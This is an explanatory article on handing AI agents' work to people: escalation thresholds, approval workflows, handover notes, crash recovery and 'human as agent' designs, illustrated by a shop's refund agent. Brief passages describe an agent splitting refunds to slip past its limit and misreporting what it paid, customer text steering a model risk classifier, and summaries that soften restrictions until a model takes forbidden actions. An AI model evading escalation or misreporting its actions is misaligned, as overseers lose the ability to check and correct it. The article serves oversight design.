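# Human fallback for AI agents: handing work to people, and whether people and models are interchangeable

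## When an agent's work falls to a person

Human fallback for AI agents means having a person take over a task, or one decision within it, when an agent cannot continue or is not allowed to. Other kinds of fallback are switching to a second automated system and stopping in a state where the machine does little harm. Companies that use agents to write software, answer customers, sort internal IT requests or drive taxis have to decide beforehand who will finish the job if the agent does not.

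### An agent that issues refunds

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, which are other software it can call to fetch information or change something. Definitions vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is slightly stricter. It also requires the language model, the program that generates text, to control the course of the work, which excludes simple chatbots that only answer questions.

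Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. It consists of a language model, a set of instructions (mostly the shop's returns policy) and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds of up to $100. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The model calls the lookup tool, and the software runs it and returns the order record. The model compares the record with the policy, asks the customer to confirm, calls the refund tool and reports the result. This loop of choosing a step, running it and reading the outcome continues until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns.

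The example is close to what developers build and test. OpenAI's guide includes an order-management agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a retail policy that requires the agent to first identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, and to get an explicit yes before changing an order.

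The $100 limit is part of the agent's authority, the set of actions it may take on the shop's behalf. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that use agents, separates authority from autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. The shop can keep the limit at $100 and still choose whether the agent checks with an employee before each refund. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, and that a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also give the opposite example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision.

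The model usually follows a $100 limit that appears only in its instructions, but if the shop builds the limit into the refund tool, the tool rejects a request for $101 regardless of the model's output.

Companies tend to draw such lines by how much damage an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests a baseline in which agents read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. The second version of IMDA's framework, issued in May 2026, includes a case study of Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT tickets. According to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, Dayos rates every type of ticket for severity, reversibility and whether a human could feasibly oversee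 it. The last criterion is less common but seems sensible, since requiring review does little good if nobody is able to do it.

### Four ways the work can stop

A second customer writes that her $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent might fail to finish this case for any of four reasons, which require different arrangements.

The agent may be offline because of a fault, such as an outage mid-conversation at the company that hosts the model. It then cannot ask for help or report that it is offline. Something outside the agent, such as a timer, a monitoring program or the customer, has to detect the failure, and the shop must have decided in advance where the case goes next.

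The operator, here the shop, may have paused the agent. Perhaps the agent paid several refunds twice that morning and a manager switched it off. IMDA advises organisations to design ways of taking malfunctioning agents offline, so such a pause is a control working as intended. It looks like an outage to the customer, but someone at the shop chose when to do it, knows why, and could have warned the staff who are about to receive the agent's conversations.

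The agent may be unsure. The customer's photograph shows a crack that could have come from the courier or from her kitchen floor, and the policy has no rule for doubtful cases. This is the situation that most design advice addresses. Microsoft, in a design pattern for AI products, tells developers to choose a threshold of uncertainty beyond which the system switches to another automated method or to a person. OpenAI's guide recommends a limit on retries, so that an agent which has repeatedly failed to understand a customer passes her on. An unsure agent is still running, so it can escalate, which means sending a single decision or case to someone or something with more authority or knowledge. (Passing on the whole unfinished task, with its records and the responsibility for it, is a handover, and takes more steps.)

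This works only if the agent, or the software around it, detects the doubt. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some ability to recognise a hard case, but it adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that is confident but wrong about the photograph will not reach the uncertainty threshold, and will send the wrong reply.

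Lastly, the agent may need to take an action beyond its authority, or may already have tried to. Even if the photograph is clear and the claim is valid, $180 is above the agent's $100 limit. A well-behaved agent stops and escalates in this case, but it should not escalate every request it has to refuse. Under the retail policy in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the agent must deny requests that break the policy and transfer a customer only when the request falls outside the agent's own scope. If the returns window closed a year ago, an employee would refuse the refund too, so the agent has no reason to escalate. An agent that confuses the two cases either sends staff many requests that they will also have to refuse or turns away customers whom the shop owes money.

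An agent that exceeds its limit may never ask a person for help. It might, for instance, issue two $90 refunds on the same order, each of which the tool would accept. IMDA counts skipping an escalation that company policy requires as an unauthorised action. A system that relies on the agent to ask for help will not catch this. The shop needs a refund tool that adds up payments per order, a monitor that looks for split payments, or a person who happens to be watching. Whoever receives the case must not only decide on the $180 but also find out what the agent has already paid, and they have some reason to distrust its account of events.

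These differences also determine what can stand in for the agent. During an outage, a second model from another supplier may work well. It may not after a pause over double refunds, and a fresh copy of the same model would quite possibly issue them again. If the agent is unsure, a stronger model might read the photograph better, but it has no way to determine what the shop would want in a case the policy doesn't cover. No model can approve the $180 refund unless the shop has given it a higher limit. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a human user should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than the user's own. By the same logic, an employee who may refund only $150 cannot approve this refund either, so the case has to go to a supervisor.

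### Approving, watching and taking over

"A human in the loop" can mean at least three different jobs.

A person may approve an action in advance, usually through an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. The model can still call the tool, but the software records an interruption instead of running it and saves the run's state. The application then approves or rejects the pending action, and the run resumes where it stopped. For the coffee machine, the prompt might show a supervisor the order, the photograph, the sum and two buttons. IMDA advises keeping such requests short and clear, since few people can make sense of long logs.

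A person may instead watch the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. The agent doesn't wait for their approval, so it runs faster, but any error they miss goes through. Or a person may take over and do the work themselves, such as opening the order, writing to the customer, deciding on the refund and issuing it. This requires much more of them than pressing a button, because they need access to the same tools, enough time, and the ability to do the job unaided.

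Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines. For AI agents, that framework and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) both adopt Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which names each level for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take control of the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

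So being able to stop an agent doesn't mean a person can carry on its work. If a shop gives its staff only an off-switch, they can end a run of bad refunds within seconds, but they won't have the tools to serve the customers left waiting. Approval doesn't help in an outage, because an offline agent proposes no actions to approve. Taking over is the only one of the three jobs that helps in all four situations, and it is also the most expensive to keep ready.

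Anthropic's figures give some idea of how often an agent needs each kind of help from programmers. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. Design guides give approval most of the attention, but the agent stopped much more often for information or a preference. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the person wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself sorted these cases into categories. I would not apply the percentages to customer service, because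 a programmer at the same screen as the agent is in a far better position to help than a supervisor who receives a stranger's refund request without context.

People also move between the jobs as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the interruption rate how many bad actions users let through.

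### Where people disagree

Designers and regulators hold four views about where people belong in these systems. The first is that people and agents can share one interface, so that software sends a task to either with the same call and gets the result back in the same form. The second is that people are a different kind of component, and that a system which treats them as one more model will handle them badly. The third, which many hold, is that a person must keep final authority over what an agent does. The management consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) write in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* that accountability stays with humans whether a company treats its agent as a tool, an intern or an expert. The fourth, which some hold, is that automatic checks and safe stops (halts in a state chosen in advance, which the system can reach without help) should come before people, so that a person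 sees only what these cannot settle. The views overlap in places. For example, the shop could let software reject most bad refunds and still require a supervisor's signature on the $180 refund.

How well each view holds up depends largely on whether people notice an agent's mistakes, whether enough people are available, and whether they can still do the work. IMDA's framework touches on all three. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far. If the supervisor approves whatever appears on the screen, her final authority is a formality. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale, and an outage that sends a thousand conversations to six employees at once would strain any plan that relies on them. Finally, IMDA wants employees to keep up their basic skills while agents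 do more of the job, since the employee who has to judge the cracked coffee machine may not have decided a refund herself for a year.

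## How a task passes from an agent to a person and back

The $180 refund for the broken coffee machine is above the agent's limit, so a supervisor has to decide, and her decision has to get back to the agent, which still has to answer the customer. The handoff takes eight steps. Something triggers the escalation, the agent halts, and the surrounding software saves the state of the run, chooses a recipient and sends her the information. She accepts the case and decides, and the agent resumes. If nobody responds in time, a default takes effect.

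Cloud companies already sell most of the parts needed to hand a task to a person and back. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) of the company Brightbeam AI, describes a draft standard for the whole path. Under CHAP, people, agents and other programs join a shared workspace and exchange messages in a fixed format. A program called the coordinator checks each message, and every message it accepts becomes an entry in a log that participants can add to but not erase. CHAP has two working implementations and is a useful list of what a handover might need to record, but no comparative trials have yet tested whether recording it helps.

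### When to hand a case over

Some triggers don't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, a refund above $100 goes to a supervisor however sure the agent is. The program that sorts actions by risk shouldn't be a language model that reads the customer's messages, because a customer could write text that leads it to rate a large refund as routine. AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by fixed rules. A model's rating can be an extra input, provided the rules check it again.

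Other triggers come from the agent's behaviour. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitor, a second, smaller program that watches the agent and hands the task to a person if the agent repeats the same call with the same parameters (say, three times), the task turns out to be complex or high-stakes, or a step takes unusually long. These triggers are sensible, but the paper's test is very weak evidence for them. The agent succeeded in 83.6% of 517 runs with the monitor and 75.8% of 512 runs without it. Handovers can't explain much of that difference, since the monitor made only three and only one ended in success. The monitored runs also lasted about 0.1 milliseconds on average, far too short for a call to a language model.

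That leaves cases where the agent is working normally and has some doubt about the answer. How much doubt should it take? Let *p* be the probability that the agent is wrong about a case and *h* the probability that the person would be wrong. An error costs *L* and a review costs *c*. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If the person decides, it is *c + hL*. Review is cheaper when

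*pL > c + hL*, or *p > h + c/L*.

So the agent should hand over when its error probability exceeds the person's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose an error costs $500, a review costs $6 (ten minutes of an employee on $36 an hour) and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time. The threshold is 1% plus 1.2%, or 2.2%, so an agent that is 97% sure should still ask, because it has a 3% chance of being wrong. If an error costs only $60, the price of the kettle, the threshold rises to 11%. For a $5 item it is above 100%, because the review costs more than the error it might prevent.

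The human error rate in this formula must be measured on the cases the agent escalates, which are likely to be hard. A reviewer who errs on 1% of all refunds might err on 10% of those with ambiguous photographs, and the threshold for those would be 11.2%. Her error rate also rises with her workload. The review cost should include the customer's wait as well as the employee's time. The formula also treats all errors as equally expensive, although a wrong refusal may lose the shop a customer, while a wrong payment loses it only the refund.

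The idea is much older than AI agents. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow considered pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject an input whenever the probability that the machine's best guess is correct falls below a fixed level, which depends on the costs of an error and of a rejection. Chow gave rejection a fixed cost and left out what happened to the rejected cases, which amounts to assuming that people make no errors on them. Under that assumption, the threshold in the $500 example would be 1.2%.

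In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to take into account the person who receives the rejected cases, who has errors and biases but may also know things the model does not. They called this learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, using examples that included the expert's answers. Their ideal rule defers whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right on that case. Adding the cost of a review gives the formula above, with a separate human error rate for each case.

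Recent work applies deferral to agents partway through a long task, which also requires deciding what to do with the work so far. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Router (2026), which uses the first part of a cheap coding model's attempt to decide whether that model should continue or a stronger one should restart the task, which wastes the earlier work.

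All these rules need the agent's true probability of error, but a language model supplies only a stated confidence. Suppose the agent reports a 1% chance of error on a batch of $500 cases but is wrong on 5% of them. The rule leaves them all with the agent, at an expected cost of $25 each, when review would have cost $11 ($6 for the review and $5 for the reviewer's own mistakes). Overstating the chance of error also wastes money. If the agent reports 5% but is wrong on only 1%, every case goes to review at $11 when the agent alone would have cost $5. The problem is worse if the stated confidence is about the same for right and wrong answers, because then no threshold can separate them and the shop can only review everything or nothing.

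The shop could have staff check past decisions and use the measured error rate at each level of stated confidence. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 2.2%, staff would have to check about 135 cases and find no errors, and they would have to start again whenever the model or the returns policy changed. Even then, the agent's confident mistakes would not trigger an escalation, which is one reason to have checks that run whether or not the agent escalates.

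Shahid and colleagues leave this calibration to the operator. In their example policy, non-critical cases get a full review if the agent's confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if it is between 0.70 and 0.85, and either sampling or no review above that. Taken at face value, a confidence of 0.85 means a 15% chance of error. If a review costs $6 and the human error rate is 1%, that cut-off makes sense only if an error costs no more than about $43. A developer who copied the policy would have to redo the arithmetic with their own costs.

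CHAP is more helpful for recording why an agent stopped. The agent declares an abstention under a category such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or an authority boundary, and the coordinator logs it and opens an escalation. The ambiguous photograph would count as insufficient evidence and the $180 as an authority boundary. Without such an entry, someone reading the log may not be able to tell whether the agent declined to decide or ran out of time. The shop can also count abstentions by category. If most of those on breakage claims cite insufficient evidence, the agent probably needs access to the courier's damage reports.

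### Waiting for hours without a running program

The agent should halt between actions. The software then saves whatever is needed to resume the task, including the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the proposed action.

The simplest way to wait for a person is to keep the program open until they type an answer. *Human in the loop*, documentation from ZenML, a company that makes software for running agents, points out that if the person takes four hours, the program must stay open for four hours, and a reboot or software update in that time destroys the unfinished run. ZenML's tool instead saves a record of the wait to permanent storage so that the program can exit. When the answer arrives, the software loads the run from the record and gives the agent the answer as an ordinary tool result, as if it came from a slow tool.

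AWS offers the same thing in Step Functions, which runs a job as a series of steps and stores its progress. An approval works as follows.

1. The workflow reaches the approval step, issues a task token (a unique string that identifies this paused step) and pauses.
2. Another program sends the token to the reviewer as part of a request. In Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)*, a published example, the request is an email with one link to approve and another to reject, and the token is part of the links.
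3. The reviewer clicks a link, perhaps hours later. The click starts a small program that returns the token to Step Functions with a call that signals success or failure.
4. Step Functions uses the token to find the paused step, and the workflow continues along the branch for that outcome.

The shop does not have to keep a program running between the second and third steps. The token and the workflow's position are stored, and rebooting the shop's own servers does not affect them. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* does something similar with a newer AWS service, which does not charge for computing during the wait.

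Unless the shop adds a login to its email links, anyone with a forwarded copy of the email could approve the refund. AWS describes a stricter version in which the supervisor uses an approval application that holds the credentials and returns the token for her. The application can also log who decided and why.

### Who receives the case, and what to tell them

The recipient must be at work and have access to the order system and a high enough refund limit. Under CHAP, a task can include its deadline, criticality and risk level, and the operator sets its own policy for using these to choose a recipient and how thorough the review should be. If the refund is too large for any one reviewer to approve, CHAP lets several reviewers vote, under rules such as a quorum or a weighted vote with a veto.

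The reviewer then needs enough information to decide. If she sees only "Refund $180: approve or reject?", she can do little more than guess. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the likely consequences before notifying her. It also recommends showing her the key factors rather than the raw logs. Xu would also pass on the original request, any partial results and an explanation of what triggered the handover.

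Ganz and colleagues tested whether it is safest to hand over everything, using language models on both sides of the handover. They took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and switched models partway through each one. They used two pairs of models, each with a cheap, weaker one and an expensive, stronger one: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The second model always received the files as the first had left them. It also received either the full record of the first model's work, a summary written by the first model, a summary written by the second model, or no account of the work. They switched at seven different points and in both directions, for a total of 58,000 runs, including those of each model working alone.

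The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weak and the strong model each arrangement recovered. At 0% the pair solved no more tasks than the weak model alone, and at 100% it solved as many as the strong model alone.

| Passed on besides the files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
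| Summary by outgoing model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by incoming model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No account | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Passing on only the files was the best handoff method when a strong model took over from a weak one, and the worst when a weak model took over from a strong one. With only the files, the weak Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with the strong model's summary, and the weak GPT model took twice as many, probably because each had to rediscover information the strong model had already found.

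Handing over the full record was also expensive in the Claude pair. A weak-to-strong handover cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for the strong model alone. Abandoning the weak model's work and starting again would have cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved more tasks. With the GPT models, however, the same handover cost $0.36, less than the $0.47 for the strong model alone. Each task ran only once under each arrangement, so small differences between rows may be noise.

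In a customer's claim, unlike a software bug, the facts come out gradually. Ganz and colleagues also tested tasks in which the user reveals the requirements over several turns. Given the full record, the strong Claude model recovered 86% of the gap on these tasks. In web research, where the evidence builds up through searching, the strong GPT model recovered 96%. They didn't try the shorter forms on these tasks, so we don't know whether a summary would have done as well. Still, it would be unwise to drop the conversation, because it contains facts that the recipient can't get from the files.

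A summary can also turn a firm restriction into a mild remark. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in invented office tasks, such as sending a supplier a document that the security team has not yet approved. One model call reviewed the case and identified the missing approval, a second wrote a handover note, and a third chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. In one illustration, the note describes the missing approval as a formality to complete later, and the model in the third call asks to send the document.

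In all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, the reviewing model had identified the restriction correctly. When the note carried the restriction over in full, it always stayed binding and no forbidden action followed. When the note left the unresolved approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases, and the last model chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated summarising, restrictions stopped being binding in 97.2% of cases but forbidden actions followed in only 31.9%, so the absence of a forbidden action doesn't show that the note kept the restriction binding.

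Sun and colleagues describe a restriction with four fields: an explicit stop, the condition that someone has to meet, the person or body who can meet it, and what to do in the meantime. They added all four to 64 notes, most of which had lost the restriction, and ran each note through two set-ups. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, and the last model recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. The explicit stop mattered most. With only the other three fields, forbidden actions still occurred in 7.0% of runs, but none occurred when any other single field was left out.

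Telling the last model to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with forbidden actions at 1.6%. But it didn't correct the notes, so the next reader would have received them with the same fault.

These percentages shouldn't be read as the failure rate of ordinary handover notes. Several of the conditions were designed to undermine the restriction, for example by repeating that the risk was low. The last model was also told to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. A human supervisor who reads that an approval is a formality might well become suspicious and call someone.

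Both experiments tested only models as recipients. A person who takes over from a stuck agent is in some ways like the strong model. She gets the case because the agent couldn't finish it, and its reasoning could lead her into the same mistake. That is a reason to show her the customer's words, the order and the payments first, and to keep the agent's reasoning a click away. But people read far more slowly than models and can ask their own questions, so the figures may not apply to them.

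The best-known evidence on handovers between people comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compares nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada before and after they introduced a structured handover between junior doctors. The outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the actions still to take and plans for what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor then restates the main points. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before. The study had no control group, and the hospitals also trained and observed their staff, so the structure may not explain the whole improvement. The incoming doctors could also question the colleague who was leaving, which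 a supervisor can't do with an agent that has crashed.

Taken together, the evidence favours a short note with the restriction at the top and links to the full record. For the coffee machine it might read:

> This order should not be refunded yet. The claim is for $180 and the agent's limit is $100. The photograph does not show whether the courier caused the crack. A supervisor with a limit of at least $180 must decide by noon tomorrow. The payment company's record at 14:05 shows no refund on this order. The agent has told the customer to expect an answer tomorrow and has promised nothing else.

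The sentence about payments matters as much as the one about the limit. It cites the payment company's record because the agent's own report could be wrong.

### Acceptance, deadlines and the way back

Sending a note doesn't mean that anyone has taken on the case, so CHAP uses separate messages for proposing and accepting a handover. One participant proposes it with a list of tasks and a note, another accepts, and the coordinator then reassigns the tasks. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a support team changes shift at three in the morning, and the outgoing leader hands over three tickets. One needs no action, and one is with the legal team. In the third, the agent's draft quotes an outdated shipping policy, so the leader uses the note to warn the next shift not to approve it.

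In this example the incoming shift accepts as a group, so the log doesn't show which employee is responsible for the third ticket. Requiring a name would be safer. The hospital practice of restating the main points suggests a stronger form of acceptance, in which the recipient has to write down the next action before the case becomes theirs. This would take a few seconds and would catch notes that nobody had read.

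If nobody accepts the task, a deadline has to end the wait. Without one, a Step Functions workflow can stay stuck for a year, the longest the service lets it run, according to the blog AWS Fundamentals. When a deadline passes, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, escalate to a manager or apply a default, which AWS says should typically block the action. Serverless Land's example rejects any request left unanswered for 24 hours.

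Rejecting a refund request when it lapses protects the shop's money, but a customer with a valid claim would be refused because nobody opened an email. It would be better to hold the payment, tell the customer about the delay and alert a manager. The log should also show that the request lapsed, so that nobody later mistakes the lapse for a supervisor's decision.

Often the agent needs only one fact. CHAP has a type of message for this called a whisper, a short question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an internal help agent asks the personnel department whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. Staff can choose "yes", "no" or "case by case". If they don't reply in time, the default is "case by case", which is a good choice because it commits the company to nothing. The agent then stores the answer and stops asking. This saves work, but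 an answer that took thirty seconds to give becomes policy for every later employee, so it probably deserves a review.

Under CHAP, a reviewer can approve or reject the agent's proposal, or override it with her own changes. The log keeps the original, her changes and her reason, and can also record whether she kept the agent's underlying decision. The shop would fix the agent differently if a supervisor paid the $180 but rewrote a stiff apology than if she offered a repair instead, because only the repair changes the decision.

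She may also be able to approve a pattern of actions, so that later ones go through without her. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and keeping it revocable. It also advises never giving blanket approval for a type of action. High-risk actions should either be excluded or require her to reconfirm at set intervals.

Finally, the software reloads the saved run and gives the agent the supervisor's decision. Hours may have passed, and the customer may already have phoned and got her refund from someone else, so the agent should look up the order again before it pays. The software should also escape the supervisor's reply, which means neutralising any characters that another program might run as commands. ZenML's example puts the operator's answer straight into a published message, and the documentation warns developers to escape such text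 first.

### If the agent goes offline

An agent can't save its state or write a note after its server crashes, so the software has to save the state outside the agent after every step.

Developers usually detect the crash with a heartbeat, a signal that the working program sends at regular intervals. In Step Functions, each heartbeat resets a clock, according to AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat*. If the clock runs out, the step times out and the workflow can send the case to a person. An agent caught in a loop might keep sending heartbeats, so developers can also limit how long the whole step can run. AWS enforces this second limit no matter how many heartbeats arrive.

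A working agent can also appear to have failed while it waits for a person. AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for hosting agents, regularly checks whether an agent responds. An agent that only waits for a reviewer may not answer, and AWS warns that the service will then end the session after 15 minutes. The developer has to run the wait separately so that the agent can still report that it is busy.

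The most expensive mistakes happen when a system crashes after an action is taken but before it is recorded. Suppose the agent approves the $60 refund for the kettle and calls the refund tool. The payment company sends the money, but the server fails before the software records the payment. When the heartbeats stop, the workflow starts a new copy of the agent from the last saved state. That state still lists the refund as unpaid, so the new copy pays the customer again. An employee who took over the case and trusted the record would also send a second refund.

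Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem. After a crash between the two steps, the record would show that the customer had received her money when she hadn't. The standard remedy is a unique request number. The software creates and saves this number before contacting the payment company, then sends it with the request. The payment company keeps the numbers of the requests it has processed. If the restarted agent sends the same number again, the company returns the result of the first payment instead of making another.

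This works only if everyone who might complete the refund uses the same number. If the employee issues it from a separate screen that creates a new number, the payment company will treat it as a new request and pay again. The shop's record should therefore distinguish a refund nobody has requested from one the agent requested without learning the outcome. In the second case, the handover note should include the request number and an instruction for the employee to check it with the payment company before doing anything else.

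CHAP's coordinator rejects any message whose identifier it has seen before. This keeps duplicates out of the log, but the payment system is outside the protocol and needs its own check. ZenML applies the same idea to people's answers. It names each question using the question's position in the run and a short code computed from the wording. If a developer replays the run, ZenML finds the earlier answer under that name and doesn't ask the person again. The match depends on the exact wording, so if the agent phrases the question differently in the replay, the person has to answer again.

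## The case for putting people and agents behind one interface

The shop's software uses one piece of code to call the refund tool and different code to email a supervisor, wait for her click and read her answer. Supporters of a shared interface would use the same code for both.

### A loan underwriter called like a program

Blocks, a company that sells software for connecting agents, states this view most plainly in *The human is just another agent* (2026). It defines an agent as anything that receives a task and returns a result, including support representatives, delivery drivers, internet-connected sensors and old software.

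Its example is a lender whose AI decides 80% of loan applications. The other 20% are unusual and need a decision from a qualified human underwriter.

1. The underwriter's application joins the network under the name "underwriter-review". It contains a function that shows her a case and waits for her decision.
2. When an unusual application arrives, the lender's software sends it to that name, using the same call it would use for a model.
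3. If she is away, the task waits in a queue. If several underwriters have joined, the network picks one with free capacity.
4. She decides, and the software receives her decision as the result.

The lender keeps her decisions as data. Once it has enough to train a good model, it registers the model under the name "underwriter-review". The software that sends the cases and the rest of the workflow stay the same.

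Blocks dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it presents the person as a quality check on a system that otherwise runs itself. On Blocks's network, the person is a participant who does work, and a manager can monitor her response times and queue like any other participant's. This view has some merit. An underwriter who decides a fifth of all applications does a large part of the lender's work, and a lender that treats her as an exception may not notice her backlog growing.

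Blocks gives no customer data, however, and it overstates the reliability of the underwriter's decisions by calling them "ground truth". A model trained on them learns to predict what she would decide, so even one that matched her perfectly would repeat her mistakes, including refusing applicants who would have repaid. The lender mainly wants to know who will repay, and it never finds this out for the applicants she refused.

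### Earlier software that called people

Amazon started Mechanical Turk in 2005. The German-language magazine article *Die App Arbeiter* (Format, 2015) describes it as a way for clients to pass tedious online tasks to thousands of internet users at extremely low prices. The article cites a US Labor Department estimate of $150 million in jobs a year. Both programs and people could post the tasks and collect the answers.

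AutoMan, a programming system that Barowy and colleagues published in 2012, made such workers look like an ordinary part of a program. A programmer wrote a question as a function and set a confidence target and a budget. AutoMan posted the question and bought more answers until the workers agreed more often than random guessing could plausibly explain. With four possible answers, three workers guessing at random will all agree 1 time in 16 (6.25%), and four will all agree 1 time in 64 (about 1.6%), so a 95% target requires four matching answers.

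This protects against careless workers, but not against a mistake that most people would make. If a photograph makes an old crack look new, four honest workers may agree on the wrong answer. Using four copies of the same model would make the problem worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement is much weaker evidence. A program could call AutoMan's function like any other, but AutoMan's quality control relied on answers from different people.

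*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) places its design in this tradition. It notes that earlier systems already treated people as services a program could call, but usually followed a fixed task structure or an outside controller. In newer designs, a language model decides during the task whether it needs a person and what to ask.

### A directory of people

Blocks' example assumes that the lender already knows whom to ask. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a directory that agents can search. Each person in it has a Human Card, a record with five parts:

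- an identifier
- a profile with the person's name, role and time zone
- a list of capabilities
- contact routes, such as Slack or email
- a current status of available, busy or offline

An agent that needs a code review searches for someone who is available and has that capability.

Under A2H, an agent contacts a person if its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the agent is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps. Its message makes one of four types of request and gives the reason, the background and what the person needs to supply.

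| Request | Typical use | Answer | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A transfer of funds or deletion of a file | Allow or deny | Stops at once |
| Clarification | Two options that both look valid | One of the options | Pauses that line of work |
| Solicitation | A missing file or access key | The missing item | Waits for the item |
| Notification | A progress report | None needed | Carries on |

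A translation layer turns the agent's structured output into something a person can read, such as a Slack message with buttons. When the person clicks a button, the layer turns the click into a record with their identifier and decision. The agent can therefore work with one format while people use whatever messaging service they prefer.

Liang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated fault. A GPT-4 agent finds a memory leak in a checkout service, searches the directory for an available expert in Kubernetes, the software that manages the servers, and finds Bob, a senior engineer. The agent can't determine which of two configuration files is live, and its confidence is below the threshold of 0.8, so it asks him. Bob picks one, the agent edits it, and Bob approves the agent's request to restart the service. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it is a single staged case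 with no user trial or measurements.

The Human Card also needs more detail before a shop could rely on it. The sample card lists "deployment_approval", the permission to release software, as a skill alongside "python". To find a supervisor who can approve $180, a shop would need a separate field for the amount each person has authority to approve. The card can show that she is available, but not that she already has thirty cases waiting.

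For permission requests, Liang and colleagues mostly have the agent keep its session open until the person answers. An operator that adopts A2H should probably have the agent save the run and exit instead, as ZenML's tool does. A2H already allows this for less urgent requests.

Liang and colleagues also treat people somewhat differently from agents. Agents can message each other quickly and often, but A2H minimizes messages to people to avoid overloading them.

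### An agent that calls on its user

The design by Tang and colleagues presents a person to the model as a tool. It imitates the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call software tools. It describes the person's capabilities (such as judgement, creativity and acting in the physical world), information (such as expertise and private preferences) and authority (which decisions need the person's approval, and what the AI may know). The model breaks the task into steps, assigns each to itself or the person, and asks for input when it reaches a step assigned to the person.

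Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips, such as three days in Santa Maria for four people from Las Vegas on a $3,700 budget. The other half outlined stories. Each person did two 15-minute tasks, one with an agent that could call on them as a tool and one with an ordinary assistant that waited for instructions. Both versions used GPT-4o and the same software tools, and the order varied between participants.

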